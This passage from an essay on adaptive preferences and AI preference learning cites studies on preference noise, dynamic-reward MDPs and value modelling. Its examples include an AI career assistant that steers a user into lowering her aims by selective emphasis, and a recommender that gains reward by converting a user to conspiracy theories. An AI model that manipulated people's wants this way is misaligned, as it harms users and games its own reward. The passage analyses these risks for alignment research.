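Asking her is much easier than running a lottery. But like the surveys of school applicants, asking won't reveal something she used to want unless she remembers wanting it. Her answer may also change from one day to the next.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, including six that appeared in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, and found that a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were.

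Some participants seem to have relied on fewer facts about the patients as the study went on. Others changed their answers with no clear pattern, perhaps because they were tired or distracted. A learner should follow a change when someone has reconsidered and ignore it when they have lost concentration, but Keswani and colleagues warn that the choices alone don't show which has happened.

One changed answer is weak evidence that an old want has come back. Suppose 5 per cent of students who gave up on the selective school have started to want it again, and that any student gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. If one of these students says she wants the school, the chance that she does is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32 per cent. If she says so again a week later, the chance rises to 81 per cent, provided the errors on the two days are unrelated. Repeating the question is less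 useful if the same bad mood, or the same parent in the room, affects both answers.

Researchers can also make answers easier to interpret. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of short clips from a driving game and asked which they preferred. One person might prefer the clip that scored more points, while another might prefer the one that showed better decisions, even if those decisions had not paid off yet. A learner that assumes the wrong standard will misread the answers. The researchers taught everyone the rules, so the researchers knew what participants were supposed to value. They tried showing people the relevant calculation, training them to use one standard, and rewording the question.

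Showing people the calculation brought their answers closer to the standard the learner assumed, and so did training them. Rewording the question helped only in some cases. People who trained on one game and then judged another followed the simpler standard, points scored, more closely than untrained people did, but they followed the harder standard no more closely. The researchers suspect that learning the harder standard and then a new game had tired them.

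An assistant could use the same idea by asking the applicant which school she would choose if both had to take her, and which she plans to list. This would separate what she wants from what she asks for. But the researchers could check their results against rules they had taught, and nobody can check what a student wants from school that way.

Asking a question can also change the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw on decades of research showing that people often form preferences while answering, and conclude that asking is an intervention. If an assistant keeps asking a student whether she has considered the selective school, she may reasonably take this as advice.

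### A reason to lower people's aims

The greatest danger comes from a system that affects the wants it measures. Suppose a woman tells an AI career assistant that she hopes to become a vet. Success is worth 10 to her, failure is worth 0, and her chance of success is 0.4. Settling for a job as a receptionist is worth 3 to her now, but would be worth 5 once she had adapted to it.

| | The assistant helps her try | The assistant gets her to settle |
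|---|---|---|
| Judged by her present wants | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 3 |
| Judged by the wants she ends up with | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 5 |

If we go by what she wants now, she should try. But if developers score a system on how satisfied people are afterwards, it scores higher by persuading her to settle. It could do this without lying, by mentioning the failure rate often and the scholarship rarely, and by praising people who are happy with less.

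Sometimes settling is good advice. If her chance of success were below 0.3, trying would be worth less than 3 even by her present wants. If it were above 0.5, trying would win by either standard. The two standards disagree only between 0.3 and 0.5, where a system can score higher by lowering her aims against her present wishes. The system could try to improve her chances instead, but if tutoring raised them only to 0.48, helping her would score 4.8 and persuading her to settle would still score 5.

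Once she has settled, her choices look like those of someone who always wanted to work at the desk. A learner trained on those choices may suggest the same job to other people like her. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying a preference a system has induced is not the same as helping someone flourish. It also warns that an assistant may follow a person's stated goal while gradually making her less able to revise it.

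### Rewards that change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse such cases with a model they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of situations, actions, the chances that an action leads from one situation to another, and one fixed reward function. A DR-MDP adds the person's state of mind θ, which covers anything that affects how she judges what happens. It has these two central parts:

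- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a, taken in situation s when her state of mind is θ, leads to situation s′ and state of mind θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), how good that step seems to someone whose state of mind is θ

They call a case normatively ambiguous if no way of behaving is best by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them and rates the first at −100. But seeing it makes him love them, and he rates each later one at 100. A system that adds up his ratings will have a total of 100 after three steps, so it does better by converting him. Bob would at first want the system never to show him any, but once converted he would want it always to.

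Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that developers might give a system.

| Objective | Whose judgement the system uses | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | It gains by giving her wants that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Hers at the end, looking back | It gains by any influence that she approves of afterwards |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | It may hold her to wants she would have outgrown |
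| Natural shifts reward | Hers as they would have developed without the system | It gets no credit for helping her develop further |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, with a ban on changing how her wants develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Hers at the next step only | It is less capable, and some manipulation pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | That of whichever state of mind the designers consider correct | Someone has to decide which one is correct |
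| ParetoUD | That of every state of mind she could reach, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | It may be able to do nothing at all |

They liken the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback to optimizing final reward, since people judge an answer after reading it. Optimizing initial reward can backfire, though it may seem safer. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but will hate it if his assistant encourages him to become one. A system that serves his initial ambition will keep him writing poems even though he rates every step at −10.

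Shortening the period over which a system plans doesn't reliably help either. If persuading the would-be vet to settle takes three conversations, a system that plans only one ahead will gain nothing by starting. But it might still show people clickbait, which pleases them at first and later makes them trust the system less. A system that planned further ahead would take that loss of trust into account.

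Several of these objectives work badly for people who have already adapted. If an applicant gave up on the selective school before an assistant met her, her initial wants are already her adjusted ones, and the way they would develop without the assistant may reflect further discouragement. Under ParetoUD, her adapted self can also veto an attempt that her earlier self would have welcomed, if she could still return to either state of mind. Carroll and colleagues consider only states of mind a person can still reach, so they leave out what she would have wanted with a different childhood.

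Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that the system knows both what people want and how their wants will change. Real systems would have to learn this, which makes the problem harder. They also point out that good and bad influence can look the same in the mathematics. If the system got Bob to exercise, which he hated at first and later loved, the numbers could be the same, but many people would approve.

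### Preferences as evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their values, and they would stop treating preferences as the thing to satisfy. In their account, a person evaluates her options in several ways, weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, and then decides. The applicant might judge each school by its music, its journey time and whether her friends will be there. Her ranking is evidence about those values, but it doesn't show how she weighed them or why.

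This gives an assistant something better to ask about. "It has no music department" and "people like me don't go there" can lead to the same ranking, but they suggest different ways to help. If the first is her reason, the assistant could look for selective schools with an orchestra. If the second is, it could introduce her to pupils from her neighbourhood who did go. But reasons can adapt too, and someone who has talked herself out of wanting a school will sincerely say that it is a bad one.

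Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that assistants follow a standard for how a good assistant behaves, which society would have to agree on. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, admits when a choice is hard, and helps her make an informed decision without making it for her. It leaves room for her values to change but doesn't manipulate them. The researchers acknowledge that better information won't settle cases where someone's values really have changed, including when those values have adapted to oppression.

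*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving AI systems "thick models of value", which represent what people care about and why. Someone might put her career before her relationships out of ambition or because of pressure from others, and a simple record of her preferences would look the same in both cases. A thick model should distinguish them. It should also distinguish a change of values she would endorse on reflection from one caused by manipulation or drift. The paper describes the approach as still mostly theoretical. The approach would also have the same problem as Bruckner's test, because the circumstances that changed what she wants may have shaped her reflection too.

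Kanwal and Tran focus on how AI systems affect the way people's wants develop, rather than on what people want. They argue that developers should measure and limit this influence so that people keep their power to choose and their values stay coherent, well informed and open to their own reflection. If the career assistant lowered someone's aims, this approach would count that as an effect of the system, not a success. But developers would still have to decide which changes are acceptable, and a system that only avoided influence could leave deprived people as they were.

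*Position* (2026) goes furthest in the other direction. It argues that human preferences often make societies dysfunctional, so AI systems should aim to be competent within the limits of accuracy, honesty and the law, and adapt to people's values only where these limits allow. An honest assistant would not exaggerate an applicant's chance of rejection. But it could meet all of these standards whether or not it encouraged her to apply.

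### Four policies and what they cost

An assistant or a city still has to act while it is uncertain. The table compares four policies by how each can go wrong.

| Policy | Where it risks paternalism | Where it risks entrenching deprivation |
|---|---|---|
| Serve present wants | Rarely | It stops suggesting what people have given up on, and officials see no demand for it |
| Serve estimated counterfactual wants | It overrules someone because of a guess based on other people | Less often, though it may push people towards things they still can't have |
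| Stay uncertain and ask | Repeated or leading questions become pressure | It takes a sincere but adapted answer as final |
| Widen the options, then observe | Officials choose which options to add, and may make them hard to refuse | It withdraws an option because few people take it up at first |

Suppose an assistant has learned that an applicant prefers the local school. It assigns an 80 per cent chance that she never wanted the selective one, in which case the local school is worth 8 to her and the selective one 3. It assigns a 20 per cent chance that she gave up on the selective school but would soon settle in there, in which case the local school is worth 5 and the selective one 9.

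Serving her present wants has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5, or 7.4. Pressing her to go to the selective school has an expected value of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 9, or 4.2. Asking which school she prefers adds nothing, because she would say the local one in either case. The selective school could instead offer her a place that she is free to refuse and let her visit for a week. The time and trouble of the visit reduce the value by 0.3. If she would settle in there, she has an even chance of discovering this and accepting. If she never wanted the school, she refuses. The expected value of this offer is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 − 0.3, or 7.5.

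Compared with serving her present wants, the visit is better if the chance that she gave up on the school is above 15 per cent, and pressing her to go is better only if that chance is above about 56 per cent. These figures assume that her later enjoyment of the selective school would count in its favour, which someone who gave full authority to her present wants would deny. They also leave out the effect on her of having someone else decide.

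Serving a person's present wants is usually best for small decisions that they can easily reverse. An assistant that stops suggesting books someone no longer wants does little harm, since that person can ask for them again. It does more harm if it stops telling poor students about selective schools, because they may never find out that the entry rules have changed. If many assistants do this, fewer of these students apply, and the city may treat the drop as proof that they aren't interested.

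A city can usually learn what groups would want under different circumstances, but not what each individual would want. The experiment with places promised at 8 and at 14 could justify opening the school earlier to everybody, even though nobody could say which children would benefit. The same evidence would be a poor reason to tell any one child that she doesn't know what she wants.

The assistant should usually ask first, because asking takes little effort and many applicants are only adjusting their choices strategically or are mistaken about their chances. It should also tell the applicant what has changed, because "Would you like to go?" means little to someone who thinks the school won't admit her. If she has heard the facts and still says no, it should accept her answer and raise the subject again only when something new happens, such as a change in the entry rules.

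Giving a student more options tests what she wants without overruling it, as long as she can refuse. This is the most expensive policy, and the assistant often can't carry it out, because only the city can add places. Holding a place for a student who may not want it also keeps another student from having it. After a school opens to students who had long been shut out, few may apply in the first year. If the city then closed the scheme for lack of interest, it would repeat the learner's original mistake. It could instead decide in advance how many years to wait, and look especially at younger children, who have had less time to give up.
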